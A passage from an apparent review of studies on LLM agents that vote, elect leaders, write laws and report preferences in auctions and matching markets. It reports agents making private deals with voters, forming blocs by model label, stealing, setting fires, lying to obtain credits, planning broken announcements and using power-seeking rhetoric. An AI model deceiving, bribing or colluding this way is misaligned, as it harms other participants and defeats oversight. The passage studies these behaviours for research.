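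Four of the eight agents are candidates whose prompts give them different attitudes. An altruistic candidate puts others first, a prosocial one wants everybody to do well, an individualistic one cares only about its own catch, and a competitive one wants to beat the rest. Some groups had two candidates of one kind. Every month the candidates write agendas, the other four agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes leads. The winner's agenda goes into every agent's prompt before the next catch. The leader then sees what everyone actually took, reports on it and opens a discussion, but it can't tax anybody or enforce a quota.

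Across 640 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised welfare, measured as the total catch, by 55.4 percent over leaderless groups, and survival time by 128.6 percent. Their result tables imply smaller gains of about 43 percent in welfare and 58 percent in survival time, averaged equally over the eight combinations of model, group size and instructions about honesty. The welfare gain ranged from 5 to 87 percent across these combinations. The 87 percent gain came from Gemini groups, which survived almost the full six months without a leader but caught only about half as much as they did with one, so leadership there mainly corrected excessive caution.

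The results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be honest show where the benefit comes from:

| Leadership | Total catch (tons) | Months survived | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Elected (average) | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |

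Faulkner and colleagues also report that elected leaders achieved 16.7 percent more welfare than fixed ones. But their average for fixed leaders includes the competitive leader, whose group usually emptied the lake in the first month. A fixed prosocial leader beat the elected average in seven of the eight combinations. A designer who can recognise a good leader in advance would therefore do better to appoint one, but elections are useful when nobody can tell beforehand who would lead well.

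Voters were good at identifying prosocial and altruistic candidates, who won most of the votes in groups with one candidate of each kind. Competitive candidates often got none. GPT-4.1 voters preferred prosocial leaders early on and became more favourable to altruists later. Individualistic candidates did well only among Gemini voters in some conditions, particularly when the prompts allowed agents to deceive one another.

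The voters had an easy task, though. One individualistic candidate wrote in its agenda, "I will create divisions among the other fishermen". A selfish planner trying to win would hide such plans, but the candidates in AgentElect were not told to win at any cost.

The comparison with fixed leaders is also slightly unfair to elections. Losing candidates stayed in the group, and in the GPT-4o runs the competitive ones took about 11 tons a month. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader had no such members. The comparison with leaderless groups is flawed too, because those groups lacked a shared agenda and a monthly report as well as an election. A cleaner test would give every group the same four candidates, then elect the leader in half of the groups and pick one at random in the rest.

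### Incumbents and private deals

Elections change when the leader has money to spend. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played a public goods game under a manager. The manager could see what each agent contributed and could spend tokens to punish or reward agents, with each token lowering or raising an agent's payoff by three. Every five rounds, the incumbent defended its record, and all candidates made speeches and could privately offer deals to individual voters.

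Groups in which all five agents ran on the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. In mixed groups, 8.3 percent of elections changed the manager, but two models just swapped the post and the group did not settle on a better leader. Low turnover is not a fault if the manager is good. The share of agents who contributed anything was highest under a fixed manager, lower under an elected one and lowest when the post rotated, so elections brought no visible gain to offset the campaigning.

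Paying the manager a salary of five tokens a round made the campaigns more corrupt. Without a salary, only the Claude and Qwen agents made private deals, at 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds. With a salary, their rates rose to about 24 and 26, and the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also made deals. Only the GPT-4o agents never did. A planner that controls a tax system can offer its supporters far more than five tokens.

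### Voting by model family

Agents may also form voting blocs without any promise of reward. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to elect a leader to speak to humans for the group. The agents ran on three to five families of open-weight models, such as Qwen and Gemma. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others. A candidate needed at least 75 percent of the votes, and the group failed if nobody reached that within 20 rounds. Agents gained nothing if a candidate from their own model family won.

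When the agents could see one another's model family, they campaigned and voted along family lines. The researchers mapped who adopted whose choice as a network, used an algorithm to find clusters in it, and scored how closely the clusters matched the families. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in groups where agents could see the families, and from 0.02 to 0.08 in groups where they could not.

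The labels caused the split, and the models' real similarities had little to do with it. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the models mostly formed blocs according to their false labels. One Qwen model, told it was a GPT model, wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Colour names such as teal and coral also produced blocs, so the reputations of the companies behind the models can't explain the effect.

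| Agents | Elected a leader, no labels | With labels | Average rounds, no labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |

The blocs also led to worse decisions. In another test, the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. With labels, the share of correct answers from groups of nine fell from 82 to 75 percent. In one run, a Qwen agent with the right answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, saying that Qwen models are usually reliable, and then adopted the wrong answer.

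The voters in Faulkner and colleagues' study chose candidates by their agendas, which served them well. Labels give voters another reason to choose a candidate, unrelated to what the candidate would do in office. In an election for a tax planner, a bloc would also gain from winning. In one of the 25-agent groups, the five families had nine, six, four, three and three members. The two largest could together outvote the other ten agents every year, as the allied pair did in the LLM Economist.

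Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents but having the system's software record them for audits. Without labels, no agent in the 12-agent games mentioned a model family. But these agents had no reason to look for allies. If blocs could win money, agents might agree on their own signals, and arbitrary colours already work well enough for this. Hiding labels also deprives voters of useful information when one family is less reliable.

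### Remedies and their costs

A *supermajority* rule makes it harder to replace a schedule. With three schedules, requiring more than two-thirds of the votes for a replacement prevents cycles. Fewer than a third of the voters would oppose each of the three steps in a cycle, so at least one voter would have to support all three, and nobody can consistently prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. With four schedules, the threshold has to exceed three-quarters, and it rises towards unanimity as the number of schedules grows. A planner that sets seven rates can choose from an enormous number of schedules, so guaranteeing that no cycle occurs would require a threshold close to unanimity.

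The drawback of requiring more than two-thirds is that bad schedules become permanent. With three agents, all of them must agree. If schedule A is in force, agent 2 has 7 and will veto any change to B or C, so agent 3 permanently gets nothing, whereas it averaged 4 under the cycle. The default when nobody reaches the threshold also matters. If the incumbent stays, deadlock favours whoever won first. If taxes fall to zero, it favours high earners, who can block every proposal and keep their income. Most groups in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiment did reach 75 percent, but those agents had no money at stake, and the researchers didn't test other thresholds.

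A *protected minimum* limits what a majority can take. Suppose every agent must keep at least 3 of the total of 12. The schedules (4, 5, 3), (5, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5) still form a cycle, but the least any agent can get is now 3 instead of 0. Somebody other than the elected planner must set and enforce the minimum, because a majority will abolish it if voters can change it. The minimum also weakens the incentive to work, because agents that could earn more than the minimum may choose to earn nothing and collect it. Paying every agent the same amount regardless of income avoids part of this problem, because an agent that works keeps the payment, but it requires much more revenue.

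*Longer terms* give voters better evidence. Workers in the LLM Economist needed almost a whole tax year to adjust to new rates, so with yearly elections they saw a schedule's settled effects only briefly before voting. A term of three or four tax years would give them more time to see those effects and would slow any cycle down. But it would leave a bad planner in place longer, and an agent that gets nothing under the current schedule would have to wait years for its turn. The right length depends on how quickly a planner can do lasting harm. Under a competitive leader, the GPT-4o fishing groups emptied their lake in little more than a month, so even monthly elections would usually have come too late to save it.

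## What happens when agents write and vote on their own laws?

The workers in the LLM Economist could replace their planner, but the researchers had already decided what a planner could tax, when it faced a vote and where the revenue went. In other experiments, agents propose laws, vote on them and live under the result.

Two simulations from 2024 came before these. GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues, gave five agents a shared resource and no government. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that even the best language models survived in fewer than 54 percent of cases. Project Sid, by the company Altera, put up to 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft, where they took up different jobs and spread a religion. It ran for four hours, and its rules were informal norms. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do over weeks, when a vote can permanently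 change their world.

### Five towns with the same constitution

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same characters, including a scientist, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could win more in grants that the agents awarded one another by vote.

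The starting constitution had five articles:

1. Agents may amend the constitution if at least 70 percent of all agents vote in favour. The proposer automatically counts as a yes.
2. Agents must take part in public life and use independent judgement when they vote.
3. An agent's standing depends on what it contributes, and any claim of progress needs evidence that others can check.
4. Agents may change their name or identity but remain responsible for what they did before.
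5. Agents earn credits through contributions and must attach evidence when they apply for a grant.

In a full town, a proposal therefore needed support from its proposer and six others. A separate language model, the town hall administrator, carried out proposals that passed. The administrator could amend the constitution, add a new tool, change the simulation's settings, or create or delete an agent. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account of the study, describes a case in which an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

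The prompts also classed violence, theft and arson as crimes, but the agents had working tools for all three. The prompts listed punching as one way to raise "influence", one of the needs agents had to keep up, and then stated that violence is criminal.

### How the towns turned out

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violations as a share of actions | Votes in favour | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
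| Claude | 10 | 0% | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% | 55–85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% | near 55% | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6% | High, on few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | No votes cast | 0 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day and had cast 332 votes on 58 proposals by the end. The Grok agents began retaliating against one another within hours and were all dead within four days. Punches don't kill in this simulation, but theft takes the credits an agent needs to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any laws. They made proposals but never voted on them, and Emergence AI reports that they all died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to survive. The Gemini population survived despite constant crime. Agents in the mixed town cast the most votes and agreed the least.

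The ranking of the towns is more reliable than the exact figures. Emergence AI counts 683 crimes in the Gemini town, 183 in the Grok town and 352 in the mixed one, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 for the mixed town. Emergence AI's account and the paper also differ on approval in the Grok town, which the company puts between 55 and 85 percent.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but they report one representative run of each, so readers can't see how much the numbers vary between runs. Each town counts as one observation rather than ten, because its ten agents react to one another. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, which hit back at once, and by the end of the day five agents had committed violations. With a calmer first hour, the whole town might have developed differently. The researchers therefore make no statistical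 claims about which model is best. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's strongest.

A larger limitation is that all five towns had the same institutions, so the comparison shows how different models behave when they can make laws, but not how making laws affects their behavior. To find out whether the laws kept the Claude town free of crime, researchers would need a second Claude town with no town hall. The mixed town suggests that the laws mattered less than the model, because its two Claude agents lived among arsonists and thieves but committed only three violations in 8,168 actions.

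Agents running the same model behaved differently, so the model doesn't fully explain the lawbreaking either. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the third committed three. Grok agents broke the law in 0.4 percent of their actions there, compared with 4.6 percent in their own town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the restraining influence of more law-abiding neighbours, though it could also be that the Grok agents had fewer partners who hit back. The researchers suggest that restraint may also explain why crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, but a simpler explanation, from Emergence AI's account, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

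### What 98 percent approval can mean

Akkil and colleagues regard approval rates of 55 to 85 percent as healthy and higher rates as a sign of rubber-stamping, but they add that 332 votes suggest active engagement. The prompt had told agents not to "simply vote 'for' everything".

The voting procedure can hide disagreement. A proposal passed as soon as six agents besides the proposer had voted for it, so the last three agents often had no chance to vote. The Claude town's average of 5.7 votes per proposal is consistent with this. If three agents oppose a law but the other six vote for it first, it passes with a recorded approval of 100 percent.

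But this can't be the full explanation unless opponents regularly held back. If the same nine agents voted in random order, two or three opponents would usually vote before the sixth supporter, and recorded approval would average about 70 percent. The Claude town recorded only about seven votes against in 15 days.

The agents may really have agreed. They could comment on drafts and revise them, so revisions may have won over a proposal's critics before the vote. But ten copies of one model also tend to find the same arguments convincing, and they may share a tendency to go along with any proposal. In that case, ten yes votes are little better evidence of a law's quality than one. Researchers could separate these explanations by making all ten agents vote on every proposal and by planting some harmful ones. Unanimous approval of the other proposals would reflect good deliberation if the town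 rejected the harmful ones, but not if it passed everything.

The aims of the laws also came from the researchers, though the agents did useful work in turning general instructions into specific laws. Flora, the resource strategist, proposed one of the first, a tax on inactive agents. Its prompt included instructions to push for taxes and penalties, and the statement that the economy "should punish inaction". Another law required research claims to be testable, which extended the starting constitution's requirement for evidence.

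### Laws that agents can ignore

Akkil and colleagues counted new articles in each constitution but did not measure whether agents obeyed them. They did check for lying by comparing what agents told one another with the simulator's records. The Claude town had 18 confirmed cases, more than any other. In almost all of them, an agent that still had credits begged for more by claiming to have none. The law on testable claims covered research, so these lies didn't clearly break it. The Claude agents also had more time to lie than most. The Grok town had four confirmed cases in four days, which is nearly the same daily rate.

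Software enforced some of the towns' rules and left others to the agents. No agent could pass a law without enough votes. In the mixed town, Flora announced that Article 15 was in force even though voters had rejected it, and the constitution didn't change. The tool for arson, however, carried only a warning that arson was banned and still worked, and Flora set at least 28 fires. After Flora had twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were the Claude agents' only three violations in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues present this as a safe model picking up bad norms from its neighbours, but Kade's behaviour also resembles what people do when nobody enforces a law.

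The researchers recommend that designers make forbidden actions impossible where they can, because the software then blocks an action regardless of the agent's reasoning. A town could require the owner's consent before a payment leaves an account, which would end theft. Software could also show an agent's exact balance beside every request for credits, so that lying about the balance when begging would no longer work.

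This approach covers only conditions software can check. A program can compare a balance with a claim, but it can't reliably judge whether a research claim is testable or whether a speech is manipulative. Software also enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. If agents cap every purchase at $100 and a repair that would save the town costs $120, the software will refuse the payment, but an agent reading a written rule might make an exception.

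Someone also has to carry out a decision. The surviving agents in the mixed town voted to create a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors set up a welcome procedure and published a letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared.

### A charter in the prompt

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) varied the institutions and kept the model fixed, the reverse of Akkil and colleagues' approach. Its simulated state had ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Each character had a detailed psychology with traumas, fears and hidden aims. Over ten legislative sessions, the agents debated and passed laws while the researchers imposed a 40 percent budget shortfall and later a water shortage.

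The researchers varied three institutions. Elections used either first-past-the-post or proportional representation. The constitution was either a minimal, weakly enforced document or a charter of principles, such as protecting minority participation and putting public welfare first. Debate was either free or led by an AI mediator that looked for compromises.

Srinivasan and Patapati built a Power-Preservation Index to measure power-seeking. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for wording in eight categories, such as calls to ban an opposition party from a debate or to bypass the legislature in a crisis. It rates each match as low, medium or high in severity, then adds up the matches, weighted by severity.

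| | Minimal charter, free debate | Charter of principles, free debate | Charter of principles, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The charter halved the index, and the mediator halved it again. These results cover only three of the eight possible combinations, all with first-past-the-post, so they can't show whether proportional representation helps or whether a mediator would work without the charter.

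The index also measures language, and the researchers applied the charter by inserting its principles into the prompts of the legislators and the prime minister. An agent that has just read about minority participation is less likely to write that the minority should be banned, even if its bill favours the same people as before. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that the index can miss strategic manipulation. A stronger test would examine the laws themselves, for example by checking whether they lengthen the government's term or send money to its supporters.

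The agents in Democracy-in-Silico wrote ordinary laws but not the charter, so the results are evidence about a constitution imposed on them. These results seem to conflict with those from the simulated market, where a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect. Part of the difference may be that firms in that market profited from ignoring the ban, whereas a legislator in Democracy-in-Silico can lower its score by choosing different words.

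### Laws that run as software

Ruan and Zhang propose AgentCity, a system in which agents write laws that software then enforces. It is designed for agents with different owners that work together on the open internet, where no company can write instructions into every agent's prompt. The system uses smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single participant controls. A smart contract might release a payment only if the work arrives before a deadline. Anyone can read the contract, even though the reasoning of the agents that voted for it is hidden.

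Ruan and Zhang divide power three ways. Agents legislate, software executes the laws, and humans judge disputes and impose penalties. A law goes through these steps:

1. An agent proposes a way to divide up a project, and at least five agents sponsor it.
2. A system agent publishes performance data, the voters take a straw poll, and they debate for up to three rounds.
3. At least 60 percent of agents must take part in the vote. Each ranks all the options, and the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons becomes law.
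4. Software checks the result against the constitution.
5. Another system agent fills in a standard contract with the approved budget, deadline and quality requirements.
6. Software confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved, and puts it into force.

Agents then bid for the tasks that the law creates. The winner must commit to a record of its work before anyone evaluates it, so the agent can't invent the record afterwards. If something goes wrong, a panel of humans can freeze an agent or take its owner's deposit.

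The agents' power to legislate is limited. Humans write the constitution and the voting procedure, and agents can't amend either or change how the system calculates their reputations. Ruan and Zhang write that agents control what work gets done but not the rules for evaluating them. These limits prevent a majority of agents from voting to abolish their own oversight, which the towns in Emergence World had no defence against. They also make AgentCity more like a company in which staff vote on project plans than a self-governing town.

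The check in step 4 covers only budgets, the separation of powers, whether agents have the required abilities, and whether the tasks depend on one another consistently. Ruan and Zhang write that it makes unconstitutional laws impossible, but a law can pass on all four counts and still be harmful. They accept that if most agents are hostile and the human panel also fails, the software will enforce whatever the hostile majority passes. The treasury also runs a deficit with the default settings, taking in $51,000 a month and paying out $98,700.

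Nobody yet knows whether the design works. Ruan and Zhang published 25 hypotheses in advance, along with the findings that would refute them, but the experiments were still in progress, so their April 2026 paper reports no results. A pilot with five agents and mock contracts showed only that the experiment was feasible. The main experiment would put 200 agents through 200 rounds under four arrangements: no rules, rules in prompts, rules in contracts, and contracts with payments and simulated human judges. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable ones and declare a finished project faulty. They predict that agents will complete more than 80 percent of projects under the full system and less than 40 percent with no rules.

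### Do agents keep the rules they make?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Ruan and Zhang report that in laboratory versions of the problem, groups that couldn't communicate achieved 37 percent of the best possible return, while groups that could talk repeatedly and agree on their own penalties achieved 97 to 100 percent. Ostrom also found that people comply better with rules they have made themselves than with identical rules that others impose. If this were true of AI agents, letting them vote on a rule would be an easy way to get them to follow it.

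The rules being compared need to be identical because a group may follow its own rule more closely for reasons other than having written it. The rule may suit the group's circumstances better, or groups that adopt strict rules may have been more cooperative to begin with.

None of the three projects makes this comparison. Emergence World did not measure compliance with the agents' laws, and Democracy-in-Silico imposed its charter on the agents. For AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang hypothesize an "endogenous compliance premium", which sounds like Ostrom's finding, but they plan to measure it by comparing rules in contracts with rules in prompts. If agents comply more under contracts, it will probably be because the software prevents them from breaking the rules.

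The closest evidence comes from Dante, who repeated Ostrom's experiments with language models in 2025. According to Ruan and Zhang, the agents achieved 100 percent of the best return when they could make agreements and punish those who broke them, but failed when they could only talk. This suggests that agreement alone isn't enough to make agents keep a rule, although a single replication with groups of five isn't conclusive.

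Experiments with imposed rules suggest where letting agents vote on a rule could make them more likely to follow it. Most of the models that chose toner suppliers already obeyed a plain command every time, so a vote could hardly have improved their compliance. Compliance with the ban on collusion in the simulated market had far more room to improve. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of firms to two groups, let one group vote on a ban, and then impose the same text on the other. If the pairs that voted colluded less, the vote would be the likely reason.

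People who help make a rule may remember the debate and feel bound by their vote. A language model can draw on its vote only if the vote is in its prompt or in a memory it looks up. Without that record, it is in the same position as an agent that never voted. Researchers can edit the record, which makes authorship easier to study in agents than in people. They could take some agents that voted for a rule and tell them their operator had imposed it, tell others that never voted that they had chosen it, and see whether either group's behaviour changes.

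## Do AI agents report truthfully when truth is their best strategy?

An agent may break a law if it gains by doing so. A strategy-proof rule is meant to avoid this problem, because no false report can get an agent a better result than an honest one. But the agent still has to recognise that honesty is best and then report the right value, and people often fail to do this. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), both parents and students often misreported their preferences under a strategy-proof rule for assigning school places. Several experiments now test whether language models do better.

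### Efficient outcomes from false bids

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran second-price auctions, the simplest case of the VCG rule. Three agents valued an item at 90, 65 and 40. In 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its true value of 90 every time. In 30 auctions with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid 90 only once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Yet in all 60 auctions, the item went to the agent that valued it most.

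Both results are possible because the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the other two agents bid honestly, an agent that bids anything above 65 wins the item for 65 and gains 25, so bids of 75, 90 and 100 lead to the same result. The theorem still holds because it allows other bids to do as well as an honest one, as long as none does better.

The false bids were harmless only because no rival's value was close to 90. Against a rival that bids 80, a bid of 75 loses the item and misses a gain of 10. Against a rival that bids 95, a bid of 100 wins the item at a loss of 5. A losing agent's false bid can also change the price without changing who wins. If the agent with a value of 65 bids 50, the seller receives 50 instead of 65. Albayaydh and Zhao report honesty rates only for winning bids, so their results don't show whether this happened.

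A planner that checks only who wins would see no difference between the two models. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that an operator could switch models and change how its agent bids without anyone noticing. Bids can also be misread. The researchers' software at first recorded the first number in each response as the bid, but that number was sometimes part of the model's numbered reasoning, which made Llama 4 Scout look less honest than it was.

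### Matching applicants to places

Many allocations, such as school admissions, don't use prices. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had five agents rank five places, which the prompts described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts explained the rule and showed everybody's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible. The researchers tested five rules, with 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, setting and set of preferences:

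- **Deferred acceptance:** Applicants apply to their first choice. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until there are no more rejections. Trying for a long shot costs nothing, because a place can still drop its current applicant for a better one.
- **Top trading cycles:** Each applicant points to its favourite place, and each place points to the applicant it ranks highest. Where the pointing forms a loop, the applicants in it get the places they point to. The others repeat the process with what is left.
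- **Random serial dictatorship:** Applicants take turns in random order, and each gets its favourite remaining place.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA):** This rule first runs deferred acceptance. It then looks for applicants who held a place for a while, kept somebody else out and lost the place anyway. It removes that place from their lists and runs the procedure again. Applicants can end up with places they prefer, but a false ranking sometimes pays.
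- **The Boston rule:** This works like deferred acceptance, except that every acceptance is final. An applicant that tries for a long shot first may find its second choice already full, so it can gain by hiding its true favourite.

The first three rules are strategy-proof for applicants.

| Rule | Strategy-proof | Honest rankings by models | Honest rankings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
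| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows compare models and people on the same sets of preferences, with instructions taken from the human experiment. The human figures in the other rows come from separate studies with different instructions, so those comparisons are rough.

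Gemini was usually more honest under EADA than under top trading cycles, and the opposite was true of GPT-5.2, so strategy-proofness alone did not explain how honest the models were. Unlike the false bids in the auction, these false rankings made the results worse. If all applicants are honest, top trading cycles always produces an efficient result, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. With some sets of preferences in the job market, it produced an efficient result in fewer than half of the trials.

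Some of the honesty may come from textbook knowledge. The models mentioned the names of rules and their best strategies, although the prompts contained neither. If so, high rates of honesty under well-known rules may not carry over to new ones. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that planners publish explanations of their rules so that models can learn from them. The models were also less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries.

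Hoshino and colleagues also conclude that models exploit weaknesses that people tend to overlook, so markets for AI agents may need stricter guarantees than markets for people. The results under the Boston rule partly support this. Agents often misreported, and those that did mostly got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. But people also misreport widely under this rule, even if they often do so in the wrong way.

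The evidence from EADA is weaker. Models lied more under EADA than under deferred acceptance, while people lied less, which could mean that the models noticed EADA's weakness. But the models lied less often than people did under EADA, and their lies often got them a worse place. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models misunderstood the rule or tried to be too clever.

### Making honesty easier to recognise

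If agents misreport because they don't see that honesty is best, a planner can try to make that more obvious. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined a stronger property called obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that wherever an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

A sealed second-price auction doesn't meet this standard. Suppose an agent values a slot at $9 and considers bidding $8. At worst, an honest bid of $9 loses and gains nothing, while at best, a bid of $8 wins against bids close to zero and gains almost $9. To see that honesty is still better, the agent has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

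An auction with a rising price does meet it. As the price climbs, each agent stays in or leaves for good, and the last one remaining pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. Suppose an agent values the item at $9. While the price is below $9, leaving gains nothing, and planning to stay until $9 can't lose money. Once the price is above $9, leaving loses nothing, while staying can't gain anything and may lose money. The agent doesn't need to think about what its rivals might do.

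Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared the two formats with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. They deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes. The table gives the average difference, in dollars, between the agent's bid or exit price and its value:

| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
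| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low in the sealed auction, whereas people tend to bid too high. The models' short written plans suggest why. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it, so the mistake was usually already in the plan.

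Agents can also plan false statements when lying does benefit them. In *When Agents Lie*, three models played six repeated games in which they announced their moves before making them. In the games with the most deception, the agents had already planned privately to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so honesty in one setting is poor evidence of honesty in the next.

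The rising price replaces one number with a series of simple choices and also removes the need to consider rivals, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The idea is harder to apply to matching, because deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only when the schools' priorities fit a certain pattern. Zhu and colleagues tested such a case by asking agents a series of questions about their favourite remaining school. Claude made 16 errors in 194 answers and Gemma made 3 in 210, while GPT-4o and Gemini made none. When asked for full rankings, the models had put between 1 and 8 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Wrong answers and misordered pairs are different units, so these figures don't show whether the questions helped.

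A planner that can't change the format can still change the explanation. Zhu and colleagues added different instructions to the sealed auction and measured how far bids were from the true value, whether too high or too low:

| Added instruction | Average error without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what happens after winning and after losing | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| State that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
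| Ask for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Ask the agent to think about its rivals | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tell the agent to avoid risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Explaining to agents why honesty is safe worked better than asking them to think more. However, the two improvements fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for testing 20 instructions. In matching, a short statement that a rejection only moves an applicant on to its next choice cut ranking errors from 4.2 to 0.2 percent.

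Agents that were told a bid decides only whether they win made smaller bidding errors, but none of their 600 plans mentioned this point. When agents were asked to consider the worst case, they discussed it in far more of their plans, but their bids hardly changed. A planner therefore can't judge whether agents will report honestly by asking them to explain the rule.

Newer models had much less room to improve. In the ordinary sealed auction, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid an average of only $0.03 away from their true values. But describing the same rule differently, by calling the payment a "price to win" set by the other bids, raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70 and Gemini's from $0.12 to $2.24. The change did not affect the two GPT models.

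In many of its plans, Claude correctly derived the best bid for the wrong auction, one in which three bidders compete and the winner pays their own bid. The best bid there is two-thirds of one's value, so with a value of $30 Claude would bid $20 and lose to a rival's bid of $25. An honest bid would have won and gained $5. Zhu and colleagues had based the new wording on research into making honesty easier for people to recognise. A planner should therefore test the exact text it will use on every model that will read it, and repeat the test when either changes.

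### Preferences that depend on the prompt

These experiments give each agent a value or a ranking and check whether the agent reports it truthfully. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) raises a deeper objection about models whose preferences change with the prompt. Guo claims to prove that under the VCG rule, some assignment of prompts will always make misreporting profitable for at least one such agent.

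The proof doesn't establish this, because its payment formula has the wrong sign. When three agents value a slot at $9, $7 and $4, the VCG rule charges the winner $7, but Guo's formula pays the winner $7. Lying is then profitable even for agents with fixed preferences. The agent that values the slot at $7 could bid $10, win the slot and also receive $9. The profitable lie in the proof depends on this error rather than on prompts.

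With the correct sign, an agent does best by honestly reporting its current valuation, provided that the same valuation applies to the outcome. Suppose an agent values the slot at $9 when prompted to finish today and at $5 when prompted to save money. It should bid $9 under the first prompt and $5 under the second. The guarantee fails only if the prompt changes between the bid and the outcome. An agent that bids $9, wins at $7 and then receives the second prompt has paid $7 for something it now values at $5.

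In theory, this difficulty disappears if the operator has fixed preferences. If the slot is worth $9 to the operator regardless of the agent's prompt, then $9 is the true value, and the VCG rule makes $9 the best bid for the operator. But the rule can't ensure that the agent bids $9. If the agent bids $5 because of a stray sentence in its prompt, it has made a mistake, and the operator misses out on the slot and a gain of $2.

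In practice, operators rarely put a value on every hour of computing. They give general instructions and leave the agent to work out what each hour is worth. The auction and matching experiments skip this step, so we can learn little about it from their honesty rates. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on working hours, most of the models often failed at this step. An operator may also have no settled preference to pass on. And if an agent reads messages from rivals, a rival may be able to use them to change the agent's valuation, which the VCG proof doesn't cover.

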